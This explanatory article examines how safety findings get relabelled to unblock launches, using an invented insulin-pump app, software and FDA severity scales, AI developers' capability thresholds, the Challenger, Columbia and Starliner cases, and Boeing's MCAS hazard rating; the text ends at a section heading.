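# Reclassifying Safety Findings to Unblock a Launch

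## How can a safety finding hold up a launch, and how can changing its label release it?

Reclassifying a safety finding means changing its rating, category or recorded outcome while the underlying problem stays as it was. This can release a launch when an organisation must settle certain kinds of problem before going ahead. Space agencies, drug regulators, software teams and, since 2023, some developers of the most capable AI models have such rules in some form. When a problem covered by the rules turns up late, the launch can proceed once engineers repair the fault or somebody describes it differently. The new description may well be more accurate, but it may also be wrong. NASA lost the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003 to faults that its own staff had recorded and then cleared for flight.

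### From report to launch gate

In an invented example, a company is a week away from releasing a new version of a phone app that controls insulin pumps. A tester notices that the app sometimes sends a dose twice if the phone loses its connection just as the user confirms the dose. She files a report, which is now a finding, meaning a recorded problem, test result or anomaly that a safety review must deal with.

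Somebody then gives the finding a severity rating, a category based on how bad the consequences could be and sometimes also on how likely they are. A double dose of insulin can kill, so the tester enters "critical". The severity owner is the person or body with authority to set and lower that rating. In this company, it is the product manager, who is also responsible for the release date.

The finding also needs a disposition, meaning its recorded outcome: fixed, closed, deferred to a later version, waived, or accepted as a risk. It stays open until someone chooses one of these. The company has a launch gate, a rule or meeting that forbids a flight, sale or release while certain findings are open. Here, no version can ship with an open critical finding, so the double dose is a blocking finding and the release stops.

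The people in the gate meeting check whether a database lists the finding as "critical" and "open". They do not test the pump themselves, so changing either label lets the release through just as a repair would.

Those fields hold judgements, which can differ from person to person. Sullivan (2010), in *Add a Security Bug Bar to Microsoft Team Foundation Server 2010*, described a scheme that Microsoft had once used to rate security flaws. Whoever filed a flaw scored it from 1 to 10 for damage, reproducibility, ease of attack, number of users affected and ease of discovery, and the average became its rating. In Sullivan's made-up example, a developer rates a database flaw 3.8 and a tester rates it 10. They give word-for-word the same reason for their damage scores, yet the developer gives it a 5 and the tester a 10. The team would have fixed the flaw before release if the tester had found it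 first, but would quite likely have put it off if the developer had. Microsoft's security staff replaced the scheme because of this problem with a fixed table, the "bug bar", in which the rating depends on the flaw's effect.

### Four scales and what they stop

Real gates use the same parts under different names. Space shuttle engineers sorted components by what would happen if they failed. The 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident describes the categories: Criticality 1 for loss of life or vehicle, Criticality 2 for loss of the mission, and Criticality 3 for everything else. The letter R marked redundant hardware, where both a part and its backup would have to fail to cause disaster.

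The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classifies its inspections of drug factories. Under its internal directive *Establishment Inspection Report Conclusions and Decisions* (2022), "no action indicated" means that inspectors documented no problems, or only problems too minor to justify a response. "Voluntary action indicated" means that the correction is left to the company, and "official action indicated" means that staff should recommend regulatory action. The label depends partly on what the agency decides to do. Staff must record an inspection as "official action indicated" if the agency sends a warning letter, and as "voluntary action indicated" if it sends the milder untitled letter. FDA's public guide *Pharmaceutical Inspections and Compliance* describes the consequences for a factory in the worst class.

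Debian, a free operating system that volunteers maintain, is a convenient software example because its rules are public. Debian's *Information regarding the bug processing system for package maintainers and bug triagers* lists seven severity levels, the top three of which are "release-critical". AI developers use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has said that stronger safeguards are required. OpenAI cut its scale to two thresholds in April 2025. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as ability that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability as ability that could open unprecedented new ones.

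| Scale | What people sort with it | Categories, worst first | What the top category stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA criticality (space shuttle) | Components | 1: failure costs lives or the vehicle. 1R: the same, if the backup fails too. 2: failure costs the mission | Use of the component without a waiver |
| FDA inspection class | Drug factories | Official action indicated; voluntary action indicated; no action indicated | Approval of pending drugs that list the factory, if the FDA chooses to withhold it |
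| Debian bug severity | Faults in software packages | Critical, grave, serious; then important, normal, minor, wishlist | Release of the package in Debian's stable version (grave and serious do the same) |
| OpenAI capability thresholds | AI models | Critical; High | Development without sufficient safeguards (High stops deployment without them) |

None of these top categories absolutely bars a launch. A waiver is formal permission to proceed although a requirement is not met, and every Criticality 1 component needed one to fly. A separate label, for events in flight, could keep a particular shuttle on the ground. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) explains that once managers cited an event as an "In-Flight Anomaly", a named NASA organisation had to resolve it, or prove it harmless, before the next launch.

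The AI scale differs from the others because a model crosses a threshold by becoming able to do something dangerous, not by having a fault in the ordinary sense. Whether it can launch then depends on two judgements: whether it has reached the level and whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars deployment of a High model until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

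Similarly, an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if the model's abilities fell well short of the thresholds or if the required safeguards were in place. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version also committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version that took effect that July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has chapters on risk reports and on their review by outsiders.

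### Six ways to release a launch without fixing the problem

Back at the pump company, the release date is now four days off and nobody has touched the code. The product manager has these options:

1. Lower the consequence. A double dose would make most users ill without killing them, he argues, and "critical" becomes "major".
2. Lower the likelihood. Phones seldom lose their connection in the half-second that matters.
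3. Move the finding to a category that does not block. The report becomes a "connectivity issue", and the gate covers only safety faults.
4. Change the disposition. The finding stays critical, but the record now has it as closed, waived, deferred or accepted.
5. Rewrite the criterion. Under a new rule, critical findings may ship if the manual carries a warning.
6. Never open the finding. This one had to happen earlier: the tester mentions the double dose in a chat, and no one files a report.

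Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, publishes the table its engineers use to decide whether a bug blocks a release. In Chromium's *Release blockers*, they rate a bug's severity from low to critical and its prevalence as few, some, most or all users. (Prevalence is the share of users who will meet the bug, which is similar to likelihood.) A medium bug that affects some users blocks the stable release, but if engineers change "some" to "few", or "medium" to "low", it blocks nothing. A critical bug blocks every release channel even if it affects few users, so only a lower severity rating could unblock a release. Chromium's engineers concede that the data for both ratings are usually imperfect. For security flaws, Chromium's *Severity guidelines* partly prevent engineers from using likelihood to lower the severity rating, since a flaw does not drop a level merely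 because it affects one group of users.

Under the same guidelines, Chromium's staff generally reclassify a security bug as a functional bug if an attack would require something that no user could realistically be talked into doing. The rule is sensible, but it depends entirely on someone's judgment of what users will do. NASA's best-known reclassification came in October 2002, after a large piece of foam broke off a shuttle's fuel tank. A working group recommended that managers classify the foam loss as an In-Flight Anomaly. As the Columbia Accident Investigation Board recounts, managers instead assigned the tank project an "action", which had a due date but did not hold the next launch. The due date was later moved until after two further missions, the second of which was Columbia's last.

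A classification rule can also exempt a part from scrutiny without anyone deciding to exempt it. Traves (1986), in *Independent Orbiter Assessment*, reviewed the rules for the shuttle's Critical Items List, which identified parts that were to get special attention in manufacture, inspection and testing. Some redundant parts stayed off the list automatically if they passed three screens, even though losing all the copies could destroy the vehicle. One screen asked whether the part was "capable of checkout" between flights. Traves wanted the wording changed to "are checked out", because a part could pass the screen even if technicians never checked it.

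Dispositions offer the widest choice of wording. When foam damaged Columbia's tiles in 1992, two NASA offices opened separate anomalies for it. One office closed its anomaly as an "accepted flight risk", and the other closed its own on the ground that foam loss was not a flight or safety issue. NASA defined an accepted risk as a known threat that the programme tolerates, whereas "no safety-of-flight issue" meant there was no threat to crew or vehicle, but either was enough to close an anomaly. In 1983, managers had closed the first anomaly of this kind after technicians repaired the damaged tiles, and the flight readiness papers contained nothing about correcting the foam loss that had caused the damage.

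Rewriting the criterion affects every later finding as well as the one at hand. The makers of the space shuttle's booster rockets expected that hot gas would never touch the rubber O-rings sealing the joints. When tests and flights showed burnt rings, NASA and its contractor increased the amount of damage they considered acceptable, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. A company can also rewrite its criterion in public. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, which had earlier said it would release no model above "medium risk", would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it took appropriate steps to reduce the danger. Whether the new rule is looser depends on how good the safeguards are, but outsiders could at least compare it with the old one.

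A finding that staff never enter in the tracking system leaves the smallest record, because it has no rating to dispute later. In November 1981, the second shuttle flight came back with the worst erosion inspectors would ever find on a primary O-ring in a booster field joint, the type of joint that failed on Challenger. Staff at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, did not enter the erosion in their problem-tracking system in 1982 or give it a tracking number. Inspectors also found O-ring erosion from the shuttle flight just before Challenger's last, but nobody had entered it in the system by the time Challenger took off.

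### Fixes, accepted risks and honest corrections

A real fix corrects the problem the label describes. If the pump company's engineers number every dose and make the pump reject any repeated number, the finding closes because the double dose can no longer happen. The FDA tries to keep its labels accurate in the same way. It will generally change an "official action indicated" classification only after its inspectors have returned to the site and verified the company's corrections.

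A team can openly accept a risk and launch without fixing the fault or changing its severity rating. Debian's release managers, for example, can give a bug a tag such as "trixie-ignore" so that it doesn't hold up the release code-named trixie, while the bug keeps its severity in a public record. Debian's *Release Critical Issues for trixie* reserves this exemption for cases that a release manager has explicitly authorised. Microsoft's *Establish security standards, metrics, and governance* requires a team that cannot meet a security rule to request a temporary exception, with a reason, a repair plan and an expiry date. More severe risks need approval from more senior managers, and an exception that expires before the repair is finished must be approved again. Microsoft also advises teams never to relax the bug bar once they have set it.

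So "waived" and "accepted" can mean either an honest decision or a relabelling. The decision is honest if the record still states the full danger and the person who signed had the authority to accept a danger that large. NASA's definition of an accepted risk required the circumstances to be unlikely to recur. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later found that foam had come off the same fitting on seven of the 72 flights with pictures clear enough to check, about one in ten.

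Lowering a rating can also be clearly correct. If the engineers discover that the pump already rejects any second dose within five minutes, then "critical" was a mistake, and keeping it would delay a safe product. Chromium's engineers follow a rule for this kind of correction, lowering the rating of certain memory faults by one level when a built-in protection should make them impossible to exploit.

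A finding's rating matters more when it is used in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Whoever writes the safety case must explain why the evidence supports that conclusion and how they have dealt with the findings that count against it. NASA (2025) describes the agency's move from process requirements towards a "case-assured" approach, and the idea has also reached frontier AI. If someone has wrongly lowered a rating, the argument may look sound to a reader even though one of its premises is false.

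The honest correction at the pump company and the convenient one look much the same to an outsider. In both, a finding rated "critical" on Monday is "minor" by Thursday, and the app ships on Friday. The timing is weak evidence either way, because final tests produce findings late, so any second review of them is also late. Which findings the team reviews again is more informative. A team that re-examines only the findings that block its launch, and never those it has already cleared, is doing a one-sided re-review. Even if everyone involved is honest, the team will correct the ratings that were too high and leave the ones that were too low.

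## How did serious faults come to be cleared for flight at NASA?

The faults that destroyed Challenger and Columbia went through NASA's reviews for years, whereas the product manager in the pump example could unblock his launch with one change in one week. For part of those years, the faults carried labels that should have grounded the shuttle. Managers kept flying by waiving, accepting or closing the findings, and before Columbia's last flight they also gave a new warning a milder label than earlier warnings had received. With Boeing's Starliner, a capsule that carried two astronauts to the International Space Station in 2024, NASA instead withheld the label after the launch.

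### A stricter rating for Challenger's joint, and a waiver

Each of the shuttle's two boosters was a stack of steel segments filled with solid fuel. Two rubber O-rings sealed each field joint, where one segment met the next, and the second ring was meant to hold back the hot gas if the first failed. A pressure test in 1977 cast doubt on the second ring. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had expected the joint's metal parts to close up under pressure, but the parts bent away from each other. This "joint rotation" widened the gap the rings had to fill. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall center, reported that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable". His branch chief signed two memos objecting to the design, and the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found no reply.

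On 24 November 1980 NASA rated the joint Criticality 1R, the category for parts with a backup. But the staff who wrote the entry noted that joint rotation loosened the second ring once pressure in the booster reached about 40 percent of its expected maximum, and that they did not know whether the second ring would seal if the first failed after that. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme when Challenger was lost, told the commission that, based on this wording, he would have rated the joint Criticality 1.

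NASA flew its first five shuttle missions with the joint rated no higher than 1R. Marshall's managers concluded from tests in 1982 that the second ring could not serve as a backup once the joint had rotated. On 17 December 1982, Marshall changed the joint's rating to Criticality 1, meaning that the failure of a single ring could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew.

The new rating was harsher and more accurate than the old one, but it meant that the joint broke the programme's rules. Nearly every shuttle system had to be "fail-safe", so that the shuttle could suffer a failure and still end its mission safely. The joint had no dependable backup, so NASA needed a waiver to keep using it. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, signed one on 28 March 1983. The next shuttle mission, STS-6, took off seven days later.

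The people involved disagreed about why Weeks signed the waiver. According to Aldrich and Richard Kohrs, who had worked on the waiver review in Houston, NASA approved it so that STS-6 could fly. Weeks denied any connection. He said he had relied on a committee's review of the booster in 1980, and that people in the programme had thought the booster "one of the least worrisome things we had". But that committee had declared itself satisfied in September 1980, well before the tests that made Marshall drop the R from the rating. The dates don't establish Weeks's motive, but STS-6 was the first mission since the rating changed, so the waiver cleared it to fly whatever his motive was.

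Few of the people who handled the new rating seem to have believed it. Glynn Lunney, a former manager of the shuttle programme, told the commission that he had handled the waiver assuming both rings would work unless the dimensions of the parts happened to combine unfavourably. He knew of no experience that showed this, and neither the critical items list nor the waiver mentioned this condition. Howard McIntosh, the Thiokol engineer who wrote the justification for flying with a single working ring, admitted that he had been hoping for a 1R. Staff at Thiokol and Marshall were still writing "1R" in some tracking documents long after the change. Milton Silveira, NASA's chief engineer, said that if he had known in 1982 that the joint lacked a backup, he would have insisted on a redesign.

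### From "not a constraint" to "considered closed"

In February 1984 a shuttle came back with burnt O-rings in a field joint and in a nozzle joint, where the booster's case meets its exhaust nozzle. Marshall opened a problem report on the field joint. In March its staff recorded that later flights might also have erosion. They added that analysis put the maximum depth at 0.090 inch, and that a ring in the laboratory had sealed with 0.095 inch of simulated erosion. They concluded, "Therefore, this is not a constraint to future launches."

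The flight reviews put the deepest possible erosion at 0.090 inch and the erosion a ring could survive at 0.095 inch, which left a margin of 0.005 inch, about the thickness of a sheet of paper. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, later described the margin to the commission as a factor of two and a half. He was comparing the deepest erosion yet found in a field joint, 0.053 inch, with the 0.125 inch that a ring could survive according to later tests. When a questioner pointed out that the flight reviews had relied on 0.090 and 0.095, he agreed. Mulloy also explained at the hearings that the 0.090 inch limit assumed the first ring would seal.

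Before each flight, NASA held a series of readiness reviews that ran from the contractor through Marshall and the programme manager in Houston to headquarters. Detail about the joint was lost on the way up. In January 1985 a shuttle launched with its joints at 53°F (12°C), the coldest so far, and hot gas got past the first ring in two field joints. Thiokol prepared a detailed analysis for the next flight and named low temperature as a factor. By the headquarters review in February, an 18-page briefing had become a single chart with no mention of temperature. The chart described the erosion as an acceptable risk because of "limited exposure and redundancy", although NASA had officially given up the claim to redundancy two years earlier.

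The assumption behind the 0.090-inch limit soon proved wrong. In June 1985 inspectors took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that the first ring had never sealed. It had eroded by 0.171 inch, nearly twice the supposed maximum. The second ring had held, but it was also eroded.

In July Marshall responded by imposing a launch constraint, its term for an open problem that stood in the way of a flight. Under Marshall's 1980 definition, any open problem rated 1, 1R, 2 or 2R was a constraint until staff had resolved it or had enough reason to conclude that it would not occur on the coming flight. Mulloy, who had imposed this constraint, also had the authority to waive it, and he did so for six flights in a row before Challenger's last flight.

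Mulloy and Thiokol's engineers disagreed about what "constraint" meant. To Mulloy, a constraint required the project to show at the next readiness review that the damage was within its experience. Brian Russell of Thiokol understood that a launch could not go ahead unless everyone agreed that the problem was under control, and said he had not realised this problem carried a formal constraint. NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the programme manager in Houston. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither the programme manager nor the head of shuttle flights at headquarters knew of the constraint, the reason for it or the six waivers when they reviewed Challenger's readiness.

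Marshall also put the constraint on the nozzle joint, while its report on the field joint showed none. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the analysis had been wrong for the nozzle joint, it should at least have been suspect for the field joint. Mulloy replied that engineers had traced the nozzle failure to the leak check, in which technicians pumped air between the two rings. At the old pressure of 100 pounds per square inch, putty in the joint could hide a ring that was not sealing. At 200 pounds, the air would blow through the putty and expose a bad ring, and technicians already checked the field joints at that pressure.

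His answer dealt with one way a ring could fail, but air from the stronger check blew holes through the putty, and hot gas could shoot through them onto the ring during launch. Inspectors had found only one damaged field joint in the first nine flights, when technicians used lower pressures. After the change to 200 pounds, more than half the missions had erosion or escaped gas in a field joint. Mulloy and Russell acknowledged that they had known about this side effect.

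On 19 August 1985, managers from Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on every known case of erosion. They described the lack of a good second seal in the field joint as "most critical", but also advised that it was safe to keep flying if the joints passed certain checks. The commission judged that the erosion history in that briefing was detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight. Marshall's silence about the waivers therefore explains only part of the failure, because headquarters knew about the erosion and let the flights continue.

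In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem. Russell recalled that Marshall's director of engineering, Kingsbury, wanted contractors to close problems that had been open for six months or more. Three months earlier Kingsbury had written that the O-rings needed priority attention. Russell listed 17 reasons for closure, some of them tests that Thiokol had yet to run. His superior, Allan McDonald, sent the request to Marshall on 10 December, noting that the problem would not be fully resolved for some time. At the hearings the chairman asked Russell why he would close a problem while he was still working out how to fix it. "Because I was asked to do it," he answered. Another commissioner, Rummel, concluded that somebody no longer wanted to be bothered with a review before every flight.

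Marshall's staff noted on 18 December 1985 that they had received the contractor's closure, and on 23 January 1986 they added that the "problem is considered closed". Thiokol's engineers argued against a cold launch in a teleconference on 27 January, and Challenger took off the next morning. A field joint leaked, and all seven astronauts died.

Mulloy and Lawrence Wear, his colleague at Marshall, testified that the January entry was an error. They said that they had rejected Thiokol's request because the problem was unresolved, but that the people who ran the tracking system had marked it closed while the letter was still under review. Normally a quality representative would have warned the readiness reviews about an open constraint. Because the problem was marked as closed, no one gave that warning or signed a waiver.

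The entry may well have been a clerical mistake, but it cannot explain everything that has been attributed to it. The headquarters readiness review for Challenger was on 15 January, eight days before anyone recorded the problem as closed, so only the December note could have affected that review. The commission also found no mention of the constraint or its waivers in the briefing papers for any flight, including those that flew while the problem was plainly open.

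### Columbia: from anomaly to "action"

Foam insulation covered the shuttle's external fuel tank to stop ice from forming. The original design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris that could endanger the crew or vehicle, because the orbiter's heat-protecting tiles were so soft that a thumbnail could mark them. The largest pieces of foam that broke off tended to come from the left bipod ramp, a block of foam shaped by hand around one of the fittings that held the orbiter to the tank. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board identified six times that this ramp had lost foam before Columbia's final mission.

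| Mission | What came off the left bipod ramp | How NASA recorded it |
|---|---|---|
| STS-7, June 1983 | A piece 19 by 12 inches | In-Flight Anomaly, closed after repairs to the tiles |
| STS-32R, January 1990 | Part of a patch of missing foam up to 28 inches across | In-Flight Anomaly, closed after engineers blamed trapped gas and made small vent holes |
| STS-50, June 1992 | A piece about 26 by 10 inches | Two In-Flight Anomalies, closed for different reasons |
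| STS-52, October 1992 | A corner 8 by 4 inches | Nothing: nobody noticed until 2003 |
| STS-62, March 1994 | A piece 1 by 3 inches | Nothing: nobody noticed until 2003 |
| STS-112, October 2002 | A piece 4 by 5 by 12 inches | An "action" for the tank project |

NASA had classified every bipod foam loss it detected before STS-112 as an In-Flight Anomaly. This meant that someone had to state, before the next flight, why it was safe to fly. The classification did not guarantee a repair, and the gas theory behind the vent holes was still unproven in 2003.

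The foam lost on STS-112 tore a hole in the insulation of a ring that joined the booster to the tank. Ron Dittemore, the shuttle programme manager, chaired the meeting that classed the loss as an "action", and he initially gave the tank project until 5 December 2002 to find the cause and propose a correction. The next mission, STS-113, was due to launch on 10 November, so the original deadline already allowed one flight before the project had to answer. Managers later moved the deadline past STS-107, Columbia's last mission.

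Managers still had to explain why STS-113 could fly. At its readiness review on 31 October, Jerry Smelser, the tank project manager, used slides to argue that foam loss had never been a "Safety of Flight" issue. His reasons were that the ramp's design had not changed and that experienced workers had applied the foam. The design had in fact changed, and the board pointed out that the workers' experience did not make another loss less likely. NASA's safety office estimated a 99 percent chance that foam would stay on the ramp. It had counted only the 61 flights since the last loss it knew of, which left out three earlier losses, and had assumed that the right ramp, which never lost any foam, was as likely to shed it as the left. The board counted a loss on about one flight in ten.

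The people at the review also had to choose between the two terms NASA had used to close the 1992 anomalies, "accepted risk" and "not a safety-of-flight issue". They chose "accepted risk", which at least meant that there was a threat. But NASA's definition of an accepted risk required people to understand the circumstances behind it, and the tank project had just been ordered to find the cause. In practice, STS-113 could fly under either term, and the board concluded that the two had blurred over the years.

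STS-113's departure mattered to the programme because Node 2, a new section of the space station, was due to launch on 19 February 2004. NASA had adopted the plan containing that date when the station was over budget and behind schedule, and its leaders feared losing support in the White House and Congress if they missed it. By late 2002 they needed ten flights in less than 16 months, and headquarters had sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. STS-113 was also due to bring home a station crew who would pass their 180-day limit if the flight slipped beyond early December. An open action, unlike an open anomaly, could not have delayed the flight.

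The board inferred from the circumstances that the deadline appeared to have influenced the decision about the foam. Some senior managers told investigators there had been no undue pressure. Many of their staff disagreed, and the board found the staff's account better supported.

James Halsell, an astronaut who worked as a launch manager, disputed that the label mattered. At a 2003 hearing, Ride, by then also a member of the Columbia board, asked him what NASA would have done differently if it had classified the STS-112 foam as an In-Flight Anomaly. "Nothing," he replied, as Fox News reported. He said that managers had already ordered engineers to study and fix the problem, and that everyone at the STS-113 review had felt comfortable with the risk.

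The shuttle's earlier history gives Halsell some support. By 1992 NASA had begun launching missions while a foam anomaly was still open, and after heavy tile damage in 1997 it flew nine missions with the anomaly open while engineers tried out corrections. They closed it after reducing the foam shedding only to its previous level. Managers had become used to flying with open anomalies, so one might not have stopped STS-113 either.

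Because the STS-112 foam loss had been labelled an action rather than an anomaly, programme rules did not require managers to discuss it at the readiness review for Columbia's STS-107 flight, and the papers for that flight do not mention it. When a piece of foam hit Columbia's left wing 82 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003, managers relied on the reasoning they had accepted for STS-113 and treated the strike as a maintenance matter. Linda Ham, who led the management team during the flight and had attended the October review, looked up the old slides five days after launch. She wrote to Dittemore that the "rationale was lousy then and still is". The board thought that managers might have responded differently to the strike, or might not have flown, if they had earlier classified the STS-112 foam as a more serious threat.

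Halsell's evidence also shows how much NASA's managers relied on their belief that this part of the tank had shed no foam for ten years before STS-112. It had shed foam twice in that period, in October 1992 and March 1994, but nobody had noticed. Halsell said that if Columbia had landed safely, its foam strike would "absolutely" have become an In-Flight Anomaly. Diane Vaughan calls this slow acceptance of events that the design forbade "normalization of deviance", and the board applied the term to the foam.

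### Starliner: a label withheld after launch

Starliner took off with Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams on 5 June 2024. Five of its thrusters failed as it approached the station, and for a time it could not move forward and had poor control over where it was pointing. Controllers and crew recovered four of the thrusters, and the capsule docked. NASA spent the summer deciding whether the astronauts could safely come home in the capsule. It brought Starliner back empty in September, and Wilmore and Williams returned on a SpaceX craft the following March.

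NASA's highest accident category, the Type A mishap, mainly covers direct costs of $2 million or more, the loss of a crewed craft, and an unexpected departure from controlled flight, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). Starliner's problems cost about $200 million, but NASA declared neither a mishap nor a "high-visibility close call", its label for an event that could have become a serious accident. By contrast, when Starliner's first test flight went wrong in December 2019 with nobody on board, NASA had announced that it would classify the event as a high-visibility close call.

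The agency declared the 2024 flight a Type A mishap on 19 February 2026, more than 20 months after the docking. Jared Isaacman, who had become NASA's administrator two months earlier, explained the delay to the workforce in *Message from Jared Isaacman* (2026): "Concern for the Starliner program's reputation influenced that decision." ArcaMax reported that he also called the decision a mistake. None of the managers involved with Challenger or Columbia made such a direct admission. Isaacman was judging decisions made under a previous administrator, but he had the findings of a team that had interviewed 66 people, so his statement was more than personal opinion.

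Because NASA had not declared a Type A mishap, the Commercial Crew Program, which had overseen Starliner and approved its flight, began by investigating itself. A Type A mishap requires an independent review, and according to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*, a declaration soon after docking would have put NASA's safety office in charge of the investigation. NASA appointed an independent team in February 2025, five months after the capsule landed. The team finished its report that November, and NASA published it with the declaration.

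It also left people unsure who had the authority to decide that a danger was acceptable. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after the fatal Apollo 1 fire, examined this in its annual report for 2025. As quoted in SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*, the panel called the failure to declare "a diffusion of safety accountability" and found that it had left staff at NASA and Boeing confused about priorities and decision-making authority. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the panel, argued that a prompt declaration would have "dramatically improved" communication about who would decide how the crew returned, according to The Space Review's *We failed them*.

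That confusion came while the astronauts were still in orbit. Some people the independent team interviewed felt that NASA had to prove the capsule unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. Others saw the optimism of certain NASA and Boeing managers as lobbying. Precourt said many staff believed the only aim was to find a way to bring the crew home on Starliner.

The panel had been more complimentary a year earlier, when its annual report for 2024 commended NASA for putting the astronauts' safety first, The Spokesman-Review reported. The two judgements are compatible, because NASA could have made the right choice about the crew's return through a process that left people unsure who was in charge. The earlier praise shows that a good outcome can draw attention away from a missing label.

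Unlike Challenger's waivers and the STS-112 "action", the missing mishap label could not have cleared the flight it concerned, because Starliner was already in space. But it could affect the flight home, the investigation and later launches. In February 2026, NASA's managers were still talking about an uncrewed Starliner mission in April and possibly a crewed one by the end of the year. When Isaacman declared the mishap, he ruled out another crewed flight until engineers had found and corrected the technical causes and fully qualified the propulsion system. The independent team also wanted the label so that the event would go into NASA's mishap database, where people working on other spacecraft could learn from it.

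An earlier decision, made before the launch, does resemble the shuttle cases. Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's uncrewed test flights, and tests before the first flight had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than they were qualified for. According to Isaacman, the investigations of those flights often stopped at the immediate cause or accepted a problem as an "unexplained anomaly". NASA then accepted the thruster risk for the crewed flight. The investigators wrote in their independent report, in a passage quoted by The Space Review, that NASA did so without resolving the heat problem, "effectively mischaracterizing the severity and operational impact of the thermal risks".

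The panel found that NASA's decision not to declare a mishap had contradicted the intent of the agency's existing rules. It recommended rewriting them so that any abnormal event affecting the safety of a crew or spacecraft leads to a timely declaration. NASA listed the recommendation when it released the panel's report in February 2026, and Isaacman welcomed the report as a whole. Under such a rule, managers could no longer decline to declare a mishap to protect a programme's reputation, although someone would still have to judge which events affect safety.

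## How did hazard ratings fail in aircraft certification and in the Nimrod safety case?

NASA's managers relabelled faults that had not changed. At Boeing, by contrast, engineers gave a piece of flight-control software about four times its original power, and nobody raised its hazard rating. The software contributed to the crashes of two 737 MAX airliners, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed all 346 people on board. The company that wrote the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, left many hazards unrated, and its customer signed off the work as complete.

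### What a hazard rating demands

Before an airliner can carry passengers in the United States, its maker has to show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) how each system could fail and how bad each failure would be. Engineers sort the failures into four categories, and the category determines how rare a failure must be and how the maker has to prove it.

| Category | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Usual proof |
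|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | No calculation |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, or a clearly smaller safety margin | 1 in 100,000 | Engineering analysis, with calculation for complex systems |
| Hazardous | The crew may not cope reliably, and a few people may die | 1 in 10 million | Detailed analysis with calculation |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, normally with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | The same, plus proof that no single failure can cause it |

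Raising a failure's rating from hazardous to catastrophic is the expensive step, because it can force a redesign. A manufacturer can defend a hazardous failure by arguing that it is rare enough, but has to change the design if one broken part could cause a catastrophe. In certification, the severity rating therefore determines what engineers have to build, long before any launch meeting.

### How Boeing rated MCAS

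The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in tight turns at high speed it did not handle as the regulations required. To fix this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS acted when a sensor reading indicated a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on any given flight.

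The dangerous failure was MCAS activating when the aircraft did not need it. Boeing rated this failure as hazardous in the extreme manoeuvres for which it had designed MCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing rated it one category lower, as major, in ordinary flight. Both crashes began in ordinary flight, minutes after take-off.

Boeing's calculation also made the target for the hazardous failure easier to meet. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international team from NASA, the FAA and nine other aviation authorities, described the method in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Boeing assumed a probability of 1 in 1,000 that the aircraft would be in the extreme part of its flight range, and multiplied that by the probability that the system would fail. A failure probability of 1 in 10,000 was therefore enough to reach the required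 1 in 10 million. The team called this approach non-standard, and thought the FAA guidance behind the 1-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests.

The ratings depended on pilots stopping the stabiliser quickly, and Boeing assumed they would respond within four seconds. That figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming and commonly allow one second to recognise it and three more before they start to recover. The Joint Authorities Technical Review team found no studies to support these times and traced the three seconds to guidance from 1968. It also cited a NASA study in which working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

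Boeing had its own contrary evidence from 2012, published in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). On 1 November 2012, a Boeing engineer emailed colleagues about simulator sessions in which the stabiliser ran away during a tightening turn. One pilot, helped by teamwork, dealt with it in about four seconds. Another took more than ten, could not stop the aircraft from gaining too much speed, and found the condition "catastrophic". The engineer asked whether training and knowledge of MCAS would make pilots quick enough to justify a hazardous rating, or whether Boeing should "step up to catastrophic" on the assumption that some pilots would be too slow.

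Boeing left the rating at hazardous. Between 2015 and 2018 it recorded the slow reaction in six versions of an internal document about MCAS, the last a year after airlines began flying the MAX. At least four Boeing employees with authority to act for the FAA prepared, approved or received these documents. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that any of these employees told the agency, and Boeing found no record of sharing the documents with it.

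The major rating allowed MCAS to misfire in ordinary flight up to once in 100,000 hours. At that rate, crashes would exceed the limit of one in a billion hours if more than one crew in 10,000 reacted too late to save the aircraft. Two pilots in a simulator are too few to show how often airline crews would be that slow, and the test involved a high-speed turn, not a normal climb. But one of the two professional test pilots was too slow, which should at least have prompted a larger test.

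### A stronger MCAS with the old rating

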